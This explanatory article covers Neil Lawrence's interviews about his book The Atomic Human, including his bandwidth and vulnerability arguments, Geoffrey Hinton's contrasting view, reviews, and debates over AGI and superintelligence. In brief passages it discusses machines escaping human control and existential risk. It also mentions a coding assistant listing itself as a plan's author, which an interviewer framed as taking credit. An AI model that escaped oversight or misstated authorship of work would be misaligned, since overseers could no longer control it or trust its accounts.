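# Neil Lawrence's interviews about "The Atomic Human"

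## The book, its author and the interviews

*The Atomic Human* (2024) is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers by Neil D. Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a system learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lawrence compares human and machine intelligence and argues that there will always be a part of a human being that machines cannot replace, which he calls the "atomic human". Between June 2024 and December 2025 he explained the idea on podcasts, in BBC programmes and in print, and interviewers repeatedly asked him whether AI would overtake people.

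Many of those questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without a settled meaning. David Phelan, in *AI is not our enemy* (2025), an interview for the magazine Monocle, described AGI as the idea that machines could master any intellectual task a human could. Alex Wilkins, in New Scientist's *Neil Lawrence interview* (2024), gave a less demanding definition, describing it as machines with the same level of intelligence as humans across a range of tasks. AI companies also differ. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed six levels in 2023, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and graded task-specific systems separately from general ones, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment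 in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Large language models (LLMs) already exist, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers train these models on vast quantities of writing to predict text word by word.

### From oil rigs to Cambridge

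Interviewers often began with Lawrence's career. He trained as a mechanical engineer. In *AGI: kind of nonsense?* (2024), an episode of the technology podcast TechFirst, he told the host, John Koetsier, that he graduated in 1994 and found that British employers paid little for the work he cared about, such as designing cars. Instead he went to work on oil rigs for Schlumberger, doing wireline logging, which means lowering instruments down a well to record the rock around it. During the long idle stretches on the rigs, he read about neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. They seemed able to solve problems that his engineering training had not taught him how to approach. He left to take a doctorate in machine learning when, as he remembers it, nobody else was interested.

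Hg's *Skin in the game* (2025) is an episode of Orbit, the software investor's podcast for business leaders. In it, Lawrence told David Toms that by about 2010 he could see that the techniques were going to work. From then on he asked how organisations put such systems to use and how the systems fit in with people. He spent three years as Amazon's director of machine learning, where part of his job was teaching teams to keep monitoring a machine-learning component after its release, because one that improves a service today may be harming it six months later. The University of Cambridge (2024) dates his return to academia to 2019 and traces his interest in real-world uses to projects in Africa, where a researcher normally has to supply the whole working system and not just the algorithm. He also leads ai@cam, the university's AI programme.

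Lawrence explained the name of his chair to Phelan. DeepMind gave the university an endowment that pays for the post, but he does not work for the company. He added that the sum was smaller than people imagine, because "academics are pretty cheap". The distinction matters because he spends much of his time criticising large technology companies, including Google. He also has a commercial connection of his own. Lawrence's slides (2026) for a talk to Bedford Skeptics in July 2026 list a company, Trent AI, beside the book.

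### How the book came about

When Toms asked why he wrote the book, Lawrence cited care.data, a failed plan to gather English patients' records from their family doctors. He dated it to the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. Lawrence thought the plan offered an enormous opportunity for health, but he watched it go wrong under people he had assumed understood both the possibilities and the problems. He concluded that they had not thought deeply about either. He began talking about digital rights with a friend, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers who had worked on digital law, and the conversations drew him into philosophy.

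Claims that a minority of his colleagues had started to make about intelligence and AI also disturbed Lawrence. He told Toms that the book was partly an attempt to understand "why I felt how I felt". About ten years passed between his first worry and the finished text, so he had been working on these questions since around 2014, about eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Allen Lane, part of Penguin, published the book in the UK on 6 June 2024, with launch events that week in London, Cambridge and Sheffield. PublicAffairs published it in the United States and Canada on 4 September. The American edition changed the subtitle from "Understanding Ourselves in the Age of AI" to "What Makes Us Unique in the Age of AI". Penguin's 448-page paperback came out on 5 June 2025.

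Lawrence meant the book for people outside the field. He told the University of Cambridge that he wanted "tech bros" to be one voice among many in decisions about a technology that will change how everyone lives. That aim helps explain why he gave the interviews. He was also used to the format, having co-hosted the podcast Talking Machines.

### The image in the title

Koetsier opened by asking for the book's key idea, and Lawrence answered with an idea from the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus. If you cut an object in half, then cut one of the halves, and keep going, either you can go on for ever or you reach a piece that cannot be divided. Democritus held that the cutting must stop, and the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable".

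Lawrence then puts a person in place of the object. Each time a machine takes over something that people had thought of as theirs, it cuts away a piece of the person. His examples start with movement in the steam age and continue through chess and translation to holding a conversation. If there is a point at which the machine can cut no further, whatever is left should reveal something about what humans essentially are.

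Lawrence told the University of Cambridge that the cutting does stop, "around our vulnerabilities and our limitations, not our capabilities". One of the limitations he has in mind is how slowly people communicate compared with computers. His answer fits the image a little awkwardly, because "atom" suggests a component, the last faculty that machines haven't matched, whereas he points to conditions of human life, such as mortality. The publisher promises "an indivisible core that is the essence of humanity" in its synopsis. Lawrence was more modest with Toms, saying that everyone is entitled to their own answer and that his is one of them.

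Koetsier was reminded of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Lawrence said that it is, as long as people believe it is, just as a golf club with a new handle and a new head is the same club if its owner still thinks it lucky. Someone had asked him about the puzzle at a launch event, and he noticed that he would have answered very differently before writing the book. His reply suggests that he had come to look for human identity in people's shared beliefs rather than in the parts.

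Lawrence also joked to Koetsier that the Greeks were philosophers, so they never actually cut anything. He later compared AGI enthusiasts to the Greeks, saying that they design algorithms but have seldom had to make one work in practice. His time at Amazon gives him some standing to make that criticism.

### How outlets presented the conversation

The timing of the interviews followed the book's publication dates. Most of the North American interviews fall within eight weeks of the September edition, and the BBC science programme The Life Scientific aired five days after the paperback came out.

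Interviewers most often introduced the subject through fear of AI. Freedom Pact's *Are AI Doomsday Predictions Accurate Or Science Fiction?* (2024) appeared eight days after the British launch. *Neil Lawrence: Being human in the age of the machine* (2024), an episode of the BBC's HARDtalk now distributed as part of The Interview, described futurists as divided over whether to embrace AI or fear it, and asked whether people should trust themselves to get it right. SHIFT's *What Makes Us Unique in the Age of AI?* (2024), whose title is the book's American subtitle with a question mark added, described the replacement of human intelligence as perhaps the greatest fear of all. This framing continued after the book's publicity had ended. In September 2026, The Health Foundation's *Should we worry about AI in health care?* (2026) still introduced Lawrence with a reference to "a slew of doomsday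 headlines".

Outlets with a scientific or technical following preferred his attack on AGI. New Scientist's headline called him the expert who says AGI "is nonsense", and he answered Wilkins's first question by saying that most comparisons between artificial and human intelligence are "pointless". Koetsier, who had attended an AGI conference in Panama City a few months earlier, told Lawrence he would have made a great keynote speaker there. Other outlets presented him more generally as a contrarian. Engelsberg Ideas, an online magazine, invited listeners to hear him "challenge received wisdom" in *EI Talks... the atomic human with Neil D. Lawrence* (2024). The summary of Luke Robert Mason's Futures Podcast episode, *Why Machines Can't Replace Us* (2024), mentions the hubris of trying to upload human consciousness. Greg LaBlanc, in unSILOed Podcast's *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2024),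 asked whether there are aspects of human intelligence that AI will never be able to copy.

Programmes about work and business presented the interviews as reassuring. Jessi Hempel's episode of Hello Monday was titled *The Case for AI Optimism* (2024), and Hg called its conversation "genuinely uplifting". Monocle went furthest, claiming in a headline that AI is not our enemy and that people should therefore still say "please" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. But Lawrence told Phelan that he says "please" for the sake of his own dignity, because a voice service plays on people's sense of dealing with another person.

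Calling Lawrence an "optimist" is accurate only with a qualification. He told Koetsier that he was optimistic because he believes in humans, but in the same interview he warned that machine intelligence, badly used, can undermine society. The title of The Life Scientific's *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy' and why we shouldn't fear AI* (2025) is more accurate because it includes both the reassurance and the complaint. "Digital oligarchy" is Lawrence's name for the few companies that control data and large-scale software. The phrase also appears in the publisher's synopsis, which Google reused almost word for word to advertise his visit in Talks at Google's *The Atomic Human* (2024), removing the word "visionary" but keeping "digital oligarchy".

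Very few outlets led with the book's answer, vulnerability. Hg put the word in its subtitle, and Philippe Mercure's piece for the Montreal newspaper La Presse was titled "Vulnérable comme un humain" ("Vulnerable like a human").

| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Audience | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | New Scientist | Wilkins | Science readers | Printed interview |
| 14 June 2024 | Freedom Pact | Not named | General listeners | Description |
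| 2 July 2024 (recorded) | Futures Podcast | Luke Robert Mason | Listeners interested in future technology | Summary; transcript "coming soon" |
| 8 August 2024 | Engelsberg Ideas | Paul Lay and Alastair Benn | Readers of essays on ideas | Description |
| 28 August 2024 | BBC HARDtalk (The Interview) | Stephen Sackur | International news audience | Description |
| 18 September 2024 | SHIFT | Not named | General listeners | Description |
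| 23 September 2024 | Hello Monday | Jessi Hempel | People thinking about their working lives | Description |
| 26 September 2024 | TechFirst | Koetsier | Technologists | Full transcript, machine-made |
| 21 October 2024 | unSILOed Podcast | Greg LaBlanc | General and academic listeners | Description and four quoted passages |
| 29 October 2024 | Talks at Google | Not named | Google staff and online viewers | Publisher's synopsis |
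| 2025 | Monocle | Phelan | Investors at a UBS conference in Hong Kong | Printed interview |
| 10 June 2025 | BBC The Life Scientific | Jim Al-Khalili | General radio audience | Description |
| 18 December 2025 | Orbit (Hg) | David Toms | Software business leaders | Full transcript |

The Orbit transcript, the TechFirst transcript and the Monocle interview give Lawrence's answers at length. Koetsier published the TechFirst transcript with a warning that software had produced it and that it might contain errors. It garbles names and sometimes splits one speaker's sentence between the two men, so it is a better guide to Lawrence's arguments than to his exact words. The Monocle text is the most polished and the shortest of the three. In the fifteen months between TechFirst and Orbit, Lawrence's examples changed from ChatGPT to the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code. Shorter quotations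 come from unSILOed, New Scientist and the University of Cambridge's announcement of the book.

The podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts of several other episodes to its users, but for most of the broadcasts the public can readily read only a description of a paragraph or so. The two long transcripts come from hosts who mostly agreed with Lawrence, while his replies to Sackur on HARDtalk, which has a reputation for combative questioning, are among the hardest to check.

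## Why Lawrence says machines cannot replace people

Lawrence made the same two-part argument in interview after interview. People communicate very slowly compared with computers, and he thinks this has shaped how they think and cooperate. People are also vulnerable. They die and can lose the trust of others, so they can answer for a decision in a way that a machine cannot. On Hg's podcast he called the first point "rigorous and technical" and the second "perhaps even more important".

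### Communication bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of information a person or machine can send or receive in a given time. Lawrence measures it in bits, a unit from the information theory that Claude Shannon developed at Bell Labs. One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. Shannon estimated that the average English word carries about 12 bits. People speak between 100 and 200 words a minute, or 1,200 to 2,400 bits a minute, and Lawrence uses a round figure of 2,000.

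Lawrence uses the example of Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of French *Elle*, who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995. Bauby wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking to choose one letter at a time from an alphabet rearranged to begin E, S, A, R, I, N. He worked four hours a day for ten months, and each word took about two minutes. That is 6 bits a minute, and ordinary speech is about 333 times faster. Lawrence argues in the book that, compared with a computer, everyone is in something like Bauby's position. To show the scale, he converts the rates into monthly salaries of $6 for Bauby, $2,000 for a speaker and, for the computer, a sum closer to the British government's annual budget.

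Lawrence gives different figures for how much faster computers communicate than people. The book assumes a network connection of one gigabit a second, so computers exchange 60 billion bits a minute, which is 30 million times the rate of speech. Phelan printed that number in Monocle, so it is the book's figure and not a misprint. Lawrence's slides assume ten gigabits a second, or 600 billion bits a minute, which gives the ratio of 300 million that he quoted to Koetsier and Toms. Notes for his June 2024 talk in Helsinki give a ratio of ten million because they put speech at 100 bits a second, three times the rate in the table beside them. The argument works equally well with any of these ratios.

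Lawrence told Koetsier that 300 million is the difference between walking pace and the speed of light, which is right for a slow walk of one metre a second. He explained the gap less convincingly, attributing a factor of a million to sound travelling more slowly than light and the remaining 300 to clever coding. The speed of a signal determines how soon it arrives, not how much information it carries each minute. A telephone call carries a voice at close to the speed of light, but the callers can't talk any faster as a result, because they are limited by how quickly people can produce and understand words.

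Lawrence then compares how much a person or machine can compute to how much it can communicate. He calls this ratio the embodiment factor, and he was using it by 2017, well before ChatGPT. His slides express it as the time needed to communicate one second's worth of computation.

| | Computer | Person speaking | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits communicated per minute | 600 billion | 2,000 | 6 |
| Calculations per second | About 100 billion | A billion billion | A billion billion |
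| Time to communicate one second of computation | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |

The last row contains a mistake. Bauby's brain computes as much as anyone else's, but he communicates 333 times more slowly than a speaker, so his time should be 333 times longer. On the slides, it is 3,000 times longer. If 5 billion years is right for a speaker, Bauby's figure should be about 1.7 trillion, so somebody may have misplaced a decimal point. Lawrence was still showing both numbers in July 2026.

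The estimate for the brain is a more serious weakness. It rests on a "best guess" that simulating a brain would take a machine like the Met Office's weather supercomputer in Exeter, and Lawrence admits in the book that thoughts are hard to define, let alone count. Much of the brain's work also goes into seeing, balancing and breathing, which nobody needs to put into words. So the ratio exaggerates how much people leave unsaid, although the gap would still be enormous after a generous correction.

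Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula One engine on bicycle wheels, and the computer to a go-kart whose wheels suit its engine. Founders at Cambridge's *Community Insights*, a summary of one of his talks, also describes people as integrated with the world but isolated from each other, and machines as the reverse.

### Guesswork and shared culture

Lawrence argues that because people lack a computer's bandwidth, they can't tell each other everything, so they build mental models of one another and act on guesses. He gave Koetsier the example of a coffee order, which somebody who knew Koetsier well could get right without asking or being told. He calls it micromanagement when people instead spend all their time telling each other things.

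He explains small talk in the same way. In the book, he says his research group spends part of perhaps half an hour together talking about the weather and the weekend because people who know each other better need fewer words later. According to the Helsinki notes, social roles such as parent or boss also make people easier to predict, and arguments start when one person's model of another is wrong.

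Culture plays a similar role between strangers, acting as a kind of compression. If two people already know the same stories, a short message only has to refer to one of them. Near the end of his first chapter, Lawrence calculates that he has used about 8,000 words, or 100,000 bits. Two computers could exchange that in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a reader needs perhaps twenty minutes. But he has also relied on the reader's knowledge of Michelangelo, the Terminator films and Rock, Paper, Scissors, which he didn't have to explain from scratch. His slides include an extreme case, the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". At 12 bits a word, it contains 72 bits, and nearly all its meaning comes from what readers know about parents and children.

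Narrow bandwidth is a plausible cause of all this guesswork, but the book also contains an example of guessing caused by a shortage of time and computing power. When a customer looks at a product, Amazon's computers give a delivery date while the page loads and only later work out how to meet it. Planning every possible delivery in advance would mean considering about 10 quadrillion of them, so the system has to predict its own later decisions. Lawrence calls this second-guessing too, although Amazon's computers have plenty of bandwidth. People are distinctive in how much of their guessing concerns other minds.

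Shared culture is also probably no longer out of a machine's reach. Lawrence told Koetsier that AI had no access to it "until very recently", and that LLMs, which he calls human-analogue machines, now have some sense of it. This is a large concession. Slow communication may explain how people came to depend on culture, but if a machine can learn much of that culture from text, it doesn't have to communicate slowly to use it.

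### Geoffrey Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, starts from the same gap and concludes that machines may soon overtake people. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Hinton (2023) explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical copies of a network can study different data, work out how their weights should change, and then average the changes. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." People have to teach each other through words and examples, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

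This advantage is large by Lawrence's own rates. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton telling the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they share their learning. At 600 billion bits a minute, that exchange takes less than two minutes, while a person talking without a break at 2,000 bits a minute would need about 950 years.

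Hinton calls a digital model "immortal" because the same weights will run on new hardware after the old machine fails, whereas a person's knowledge dies with the brain that holds it. He thinks digital minds should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. Lawrence agrees with Hinton on the facts, but thinks slow communication and death made human intelligence the kind of thing it is. Hinton sees these limits as handicaps, and says digital intelligence "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

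Hinton and Lawrence could both be right, because Hinton is asking which sort of system will learn more and Lawrence is asking whether a machine can be the same sort of thing as a person. But interviewers mostly wanted to know whether AI would overtake people, and on that question the bandwidth gap supports Hinton, because communicating slowly does not protect people from a faster competitor.

Lawrence's best reply is that speed doesn't bring understanding. In his conversation with Koetsier, he compared machines' relationship to human culture with people's relationship to evolution. His slides appear to show evolution passing on information at about one bit every nineteen years, some 20 billion times slower than speech. Yet this slow process produced an ecology so complex that people damage it without understanding what they are doing. A fast machine might damage human culture in the same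 way. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a limit on what machines could eventually learn, since people have learned a great deal about ecology by studying it.

### Vulnerability and accountability

Lawrence told New Scientist that people die, see those close to them die, suffer betrayal and lose their reputations, and that "it's these things that a computer can't experience that make us special". This argument from vulnerability doesn't depend on people being better than machines at anything.

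Lawrence explained his reasoning most fully on Hg's podcast. Life is short and attention is limited, so when people devote part of their lives to an idea or a company, the choice has meaning because they give up something to make it. If they make mistakes, others can remind them of what they said before. A machine has nothing comparable to lose. Lawrence concluded that it therefore cannot be accountable, and that it also cannot have agency under many philosophical definitions, which require exposure to vulnerabilities that people share.

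Lawrence's everyday example came from Cursor, a coding assistant. He always agrees a plan with it before it writes any code, and he noticed that it was listing "AI Assistants" as the plan's author. He objected, even though the assistant writes most of the lines, because he presents the code to other people and is at fault if he misses an embarrassing mistake. Toms exaggerated the importance of a line of text in a file by describing the tool as trying to take authorship from Lawrence. The example illustrates a social rule, that the author is whoever answers for the work. Lawrence said this matters little for most of his research code but a great deal for legal, medical and financial decisions. He thinks European data protection law already has the right intention, because it singles out decisions with serious consequences.

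Lawrence told Koetsier that "AI is the River God," referring to the law code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi. The code's second law sent some accused people into the river and let the outcome decide the case. (The transcript dates the code to 1200 BC, but historians put it at around 1750 BC.) Lawrence can see why a judge would like this, since the river god makes the decision and the judge can't be wrong. Modern courts rely instead on judges who risk their professional reputations, and on juries who understand the circumstances of the person on trial. He wants people who make such decisions to feel what is at stake, as he did when the thought of losing a child made the hairs on his neck stand up.

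His other example for Koetsier was a teacher. After somebody at a talk suggested that LLMs could do all early teaching, Lawrence told the story of Ian Wright, who grew up with a single mother in one room and later played football for Arsenal. One teacher, who had been a Spitfire pilot in the Second World War, believed in him and turned his life around. In a well-known video, the teacher appears behind Wright after decades apart, and Wright is overcome. Lawrence said that AI could not replace that. The story fits his point about attention, because the teacher could have given his time to something else. But it is a single case, and we would need evidence to know whether children could draw similar confidence from a machine.

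These examples are good reasons not to hand certain decisions to machines. They don't show that a machine would make those decisions badly, and Lawrence doesn't claim that it would. He told Toms that machines are "in many cases better than us at a quality of a particular decision". This weakens the comparison with the river, which had no information about who was guilty. A defendant might reasonably prefer a system that judged cases more accurately than a court, even though the system would have no reputation to lose.

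A machine cannot be disgraced for a bad ruling, so in one sense it cannot replace a judge. But it may still be able to write the ruling, and an institution may decide that this is enough. Lawrence told Phelan that in banking, law and accounting, digital systems have "sort of eliminated" the ability of human judgement to influence individual decisions. If so, people's vulnerability is a reason to resist replacing them, but it won't stop institutions from doing it.

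Another difficulty is that companies don't feel shame, yet courts fine them and customers desert them, and Lawrence told Toms that a brand can carry a firm's reputation. He might answer that people are accountable for what every company does. But people could be accountable for a machine in the same way, so requiring accountability would still allow many automated decisions. Lawrence's claim to New Scientist that machines will "never" have human limitations is also not obviously true. Hinton describes a low-power analogue computer that he calls mortal, because its knowledge would depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware and would die with it. Such a machine would have something to lose, although it might not care about losing it.

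The two halves of Lawrence's argument also conflict. He takes responsibility for whatever Cursor writes, but a machine can produce code far faster than anyone can read it. Someone who approves thousands of lines without reading them can take the blame afterwards, but has not exercised the judgement that makes accountability worth having.

### What the reviewers thought

The bandwidth argument impressed Matthew Syed, who wrote in the Sunday Times that he was "gripped by this insight" and that people find their "highest meaning" in the struggle against inarticulacy. Adam Rutherford, in the Guardian, credited Lawrence with "novel insight into what intelligence is" and an "admirable central humanist message". These quotations come from the praise that Penguin chose to print. Rutherford also disliked the early appearance of the Terminator and wanted more diverse voices. Lawrence replied on his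 website, calling the review "slightly odd" but accepting that he could have done more about diversity.

In *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, Norman Lewis (2024) attacked the emphasis on vulnerability, objecting to the portrayal of people as "fragile, limited and 'atomic'" when they had created the technology. This is a little unfair, since Lawrence treats weakness as the source of trust and cooperation. But Lewis has a point that defining humanity by its limitations leaves out a lot of what people have achieved.

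Reviewers disagreed most about Lawrence's heavy use of analogy. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, called the book "dense", enjoyed its range, and said its readers would be an asset to any pub quiz team. It found many of the arguments insightful but doubted that the book would settle many of the factual questions about AI. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly was much harsher, calling the book "muddled" and its analogies "convoluted". Its reviewer complained that Lawrence describes General Eisenhower's preparations for D-Day at length but barely develops the comparison with AI, and that a chapter on a disastrous 2006 drug trial makes only the simple point that people should be wary of algorithms they don't understand.

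The opening chapters do explain why Eisenhower is in the book. He commanded a million waiting troops but could absorb only a little information, so his power depended on what other people chose to tell him. Still, the complaint is hard to dismiss, because even Brian Clegg, who gave the book four stars and called its central point excellent, found the storytelling close to a stream of consciousness. Lawrence replied that he had mixed the stories deliberately to invite readers to contribute their own thinking. But by his own account of communication, an analogy saves words only when the reader can see what it refers to, and some reviewers thought he had left too much unsaid.

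## Questions about superintelligence and existential risk

Koetsier, Phelan and Toms each asked Lawrence about machines overtaking people. He answered all three confidently, and only Koetsier offered anything like a counter-argument.

### What the interviewers asked

Koetsier asked Lawrence to describe the present state of AI and its progress towards AGI. Lawrence rejected the premise, calling AGI "kind of nonsense" and blaming the idea on a misunderstanding of intelligence. Koetsier agreed that intelligence is many different things, but described the hope behind AGI, which is that machines are already superhuman at some tasks, so if engineers combine enough of these parts and add something to manage them, perhaps Data, the android from *Star Trek*, "will pop out". Lawrence compared this with Chitty Chitty Bang Bang, the flying car of the children's story, and said people can believe in such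 things if they never have to build them. AGI and the complexity of intelligence take up nearly 13 minutes in Koetsier's chapter list, but he didn't return to the objection.

Phelan asked, "Should we be afraid of AI?" and noted that in the book Lawrence considers it unlikely that machines will become so clever that they escape human control. "To the extent that it could happen, it has already happened," Lawrence replied, and described how digital systems in banking have pushed human judgement aside. His reply addressed a different question, because Phelan had asked about very clever machines. Banking software can leave a clerk with no say in a decision without being clever, and the bank's managers can still replace the software. In the printed interview, Phelan's next question is about the benefits of AI.

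On Hg's podcast, Toms said it was "fairly provocative" of Lawrence to think that AI will not lead to "some form of singular superintelligence". Lawrence replied that the provocative view was that people are simple enough to replicate in a computer. Here too he answered a different question, because a machine could outperform people without being a copy of one, as a calculator does at arithmetic. He said that clever people who disagree with him lack "Socratic wisdom", an awareness of how little they know.

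Later in the same interview, Lawrence called it "a fool's game" to predict what will happen, but not to predict what won't. This rule fits poorly with the Socratic wisdom he recommends, because saying that a technology will never do something requires at least as much knowledge of the future as saying that it will.

### The faster horse

Lawrence begins the book in a casino penthouse in Nevada in December 2013, where Mark Zuckerberg was launching Facebook's AI laboratory. In a probably untrue story, Henry Ford remarked that car buyers, left to name their own wishes, would only have requested "a faster horse". Lawrence wondered whether Zuckerberg, as a customer for machine intelligence, was asking for "a smarter human". He was also uneasy about DeepMind's ambition to "solve" intelligence, which he thinks is less like a crossword than a riddle whose wording may be misleading.

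In a 2023 lecture at Oxford, Lawrence argued that a smarter human is the wrong thing to ask for. He said that constraints define human beings, so it is "a nonsense" to talk about a more intelligent one. He also joked that with a faster horse the world would already have autonomous vehicles, so maybe the customer is always right.

Lawrence told Koetsier that even horses are more complicated than the story suggests. They give confidence to children with autism or disabilities, and they help riders forget their daily lives, so an engineer who copied only their speed would miss much of what they do.

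The history of the horse is less comforting than Lawrence makes it sound. Horses still help children, but cars replaced them on the roads without having to do that. Machines could likewise take over most paid work, leaving people the jobs that others specifically want a human to do. Lawrence told Toms that he finds predictions of a world without jobs "absurd", partly because people will always be interested in other people. He may be right about that interest, but people in rich countries also still keep horses mainly out of affection.

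### The artificial general vehicle

Lawrence's other comparison is with an "artificial general vehicle". He asked Koetsier whether it would be a bicycle, a Ford pickup truck or an SR-71, the American spy plane that could outrun missiles. The answer depends on the journey. He told Phelan more briefly that no vehicle is right both for going to the shop at the end of the road and for going to New York.

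No vehicle suits every journey, because one that carries more is heavier and therefore slower. Lawrence told Koetsier that intelligence involves similar trade-offs, such as the one between planning and improvising. A planner does better when a task goes as expected and an improviser when it doesn't, but each has to choose an approach before knowing which will happen. Lawrence concluded that no single intelligence can be best and that people benefit from having many kinds.

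He also complained that AI developers admire the mental equivalent of a Ferrari when the world mostly needs delivery vans. He said they had taught machines chess, Go and translation, but not the no-look passes of the American footballer Patrick Mahomes. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is an extraordinary advance, but it fits his complaint because mathematics is the kind of skill AI developers admire.

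The vehicle argument shows that no system can be the best at everything, but neither AGI nor superintelligence requires that. A family car isn't the ideal vehicle for many journeys, yet it is better than a horse on almost every road. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term popular, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that is better than people at both planning and improvising is ahead of them however the two skills are weighted.

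Software can also avoid some of the conflicts that limit a vehicle. A car has to take its whole body on every trip, but a computer can run one copy of a program that plans and another that improvises, and compare the results. Koetsier was suggesting something close to this when he talked about combining parts. The conflict between planning and improvising remains when there is only one chance to act, as in an emergency operation, but human surgeons face it too.

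If having limits ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it either. They can work out how to send probes to other planets, but they can't reverse a strong cryptographic hash, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. Intelligence can be more or less general, and *General intelligence*, an essay on the concept, points out that human intelligence applies to far more problems than a chimpanzee's.

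The same essay refers to universal intelligence, a formal measure by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It adds up a program's scores across every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more, and the weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe one. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, but the measure does offer a definition, and Lawrence had complained to Koetsier that AGI enthusiasts rarely give one.

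Lawrence's criticism of how loosely people use the term AGI is better supported. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions, so people can look at the same technology and disagree about whether AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Lawrence calls LLMs "absolutely extraordinary" and AGI nonsense, so some of his disagreement with Chen is about what the term means.

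### Do machines' abilities rise together?

If intelligence were like transport, we might expect a machine that improved at one task to get worse at others, or at least no better. Older AI looked like this. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, a computer that outperformed people at chess but couldn't apply its ability to anything else. A self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera couldn't make a valid move.

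LLMs are different because one model can write software, translate a letter and explain a contract, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found one main dimension behind much of the variation in scores and interpreted it as general capability. A second, smaller dimension distinguished models, especially Anthropic's Claude, that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics.

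The second dimension gives Lawrence some support, because it suggests that strengths don't always come together. The first counts against him, though abilities may rise together simply because a company with more money and computing power can improve its model at many tasks at once. The tests also leave out most physical skills, including anything like a Mahomes pass. But office workers who want to know whether a machine will overtake them have little reason to care why its abilities are rising together.

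### Spearman, Galton and eugenics

Lawrence also objects to the origins of the idea of general intelligence. He told Koetsier that the term goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who was trying to support Francis Galton's theory that intelligence is like height. Galton founded eugenics, the movement to "improve" the human population through selective breeding. In Lawrence's account, Britons feared competition from Germany and thought they needed to breed more intelligent people. He sees similar thinking in current demands for a better AI than China's.

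Spearman found that people who do well in one kind of mental test tend to do well in others, and he inferred a common factor, which psychologists call *g*. But *General intelligence* treats *g* as a separate concept from general intelligence. Spearman was measuring differences between people, whereas the essay is about an ability that people share and that chimpanzees have to a much smaller degree. Someone could reject *g* and still expect machines to match people at most tasks.

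Lawrence's own subject has a similar history. In the Oxford lecture, he acknowledged that most early mathematical statisticians were involved in eugenics in one form or another. He also defended mathematical statistics, warning that big data enthusiasts were forgetting its "hard lessons". If its founders' politics don't discredit statistics, the same reasoning applies to the idea of general intelligence.

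The history works better as a warning about attitudes to intelligence. Lawrence thinks that treating intelligence as a ladder misleads governments and gives power to people with a simplistic view of it, at the expense of teachers, doctors and lawyers. This could happen even if nobody builds AGI.

### What other researchers expect

Lawrence told Toms that "pretty much no one" in his research community held the view he was attacking, that people are simple enough to replicate in a computer, and that the few who did were vocal and often quoted. Because Toms had asked about superintelligence, listeners to Hg's podcast could easily have thought Lawrence meant belief in superintelligence, and surveys of researchers contradict that version of the claim.

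Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047 if science continued without disruption. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The answers date from 2023, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but these opinions were not limited to a tiny minority.

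Lawrence has more support on the narrower question of whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field, and about three-quarters thought this unlikely or very unlikely. But a researcher can doubt one route to AGI without thinking that the whole idea is nonsense.

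### Existential risk as two separate problems

Koetsier got Lawrence's fullest answer on existential risk by asking how people could protect themselves from systems that will be smarter than them in some respects. He pointed out that much simpler systems had already crashed stock markets and made the Soviet Union think American nuclear missiles were seconds away.

Lawrence replied that existential risk "conflates two things, power asymmetries and automated decision making". He said people imagine an entity that dominates society and makes its decisions without human intervention, but concentrated power is already harmful. He doubted that society would ever reach the technical kind of existential risk, because the fragility of such concentrated power would overwhelm society first.

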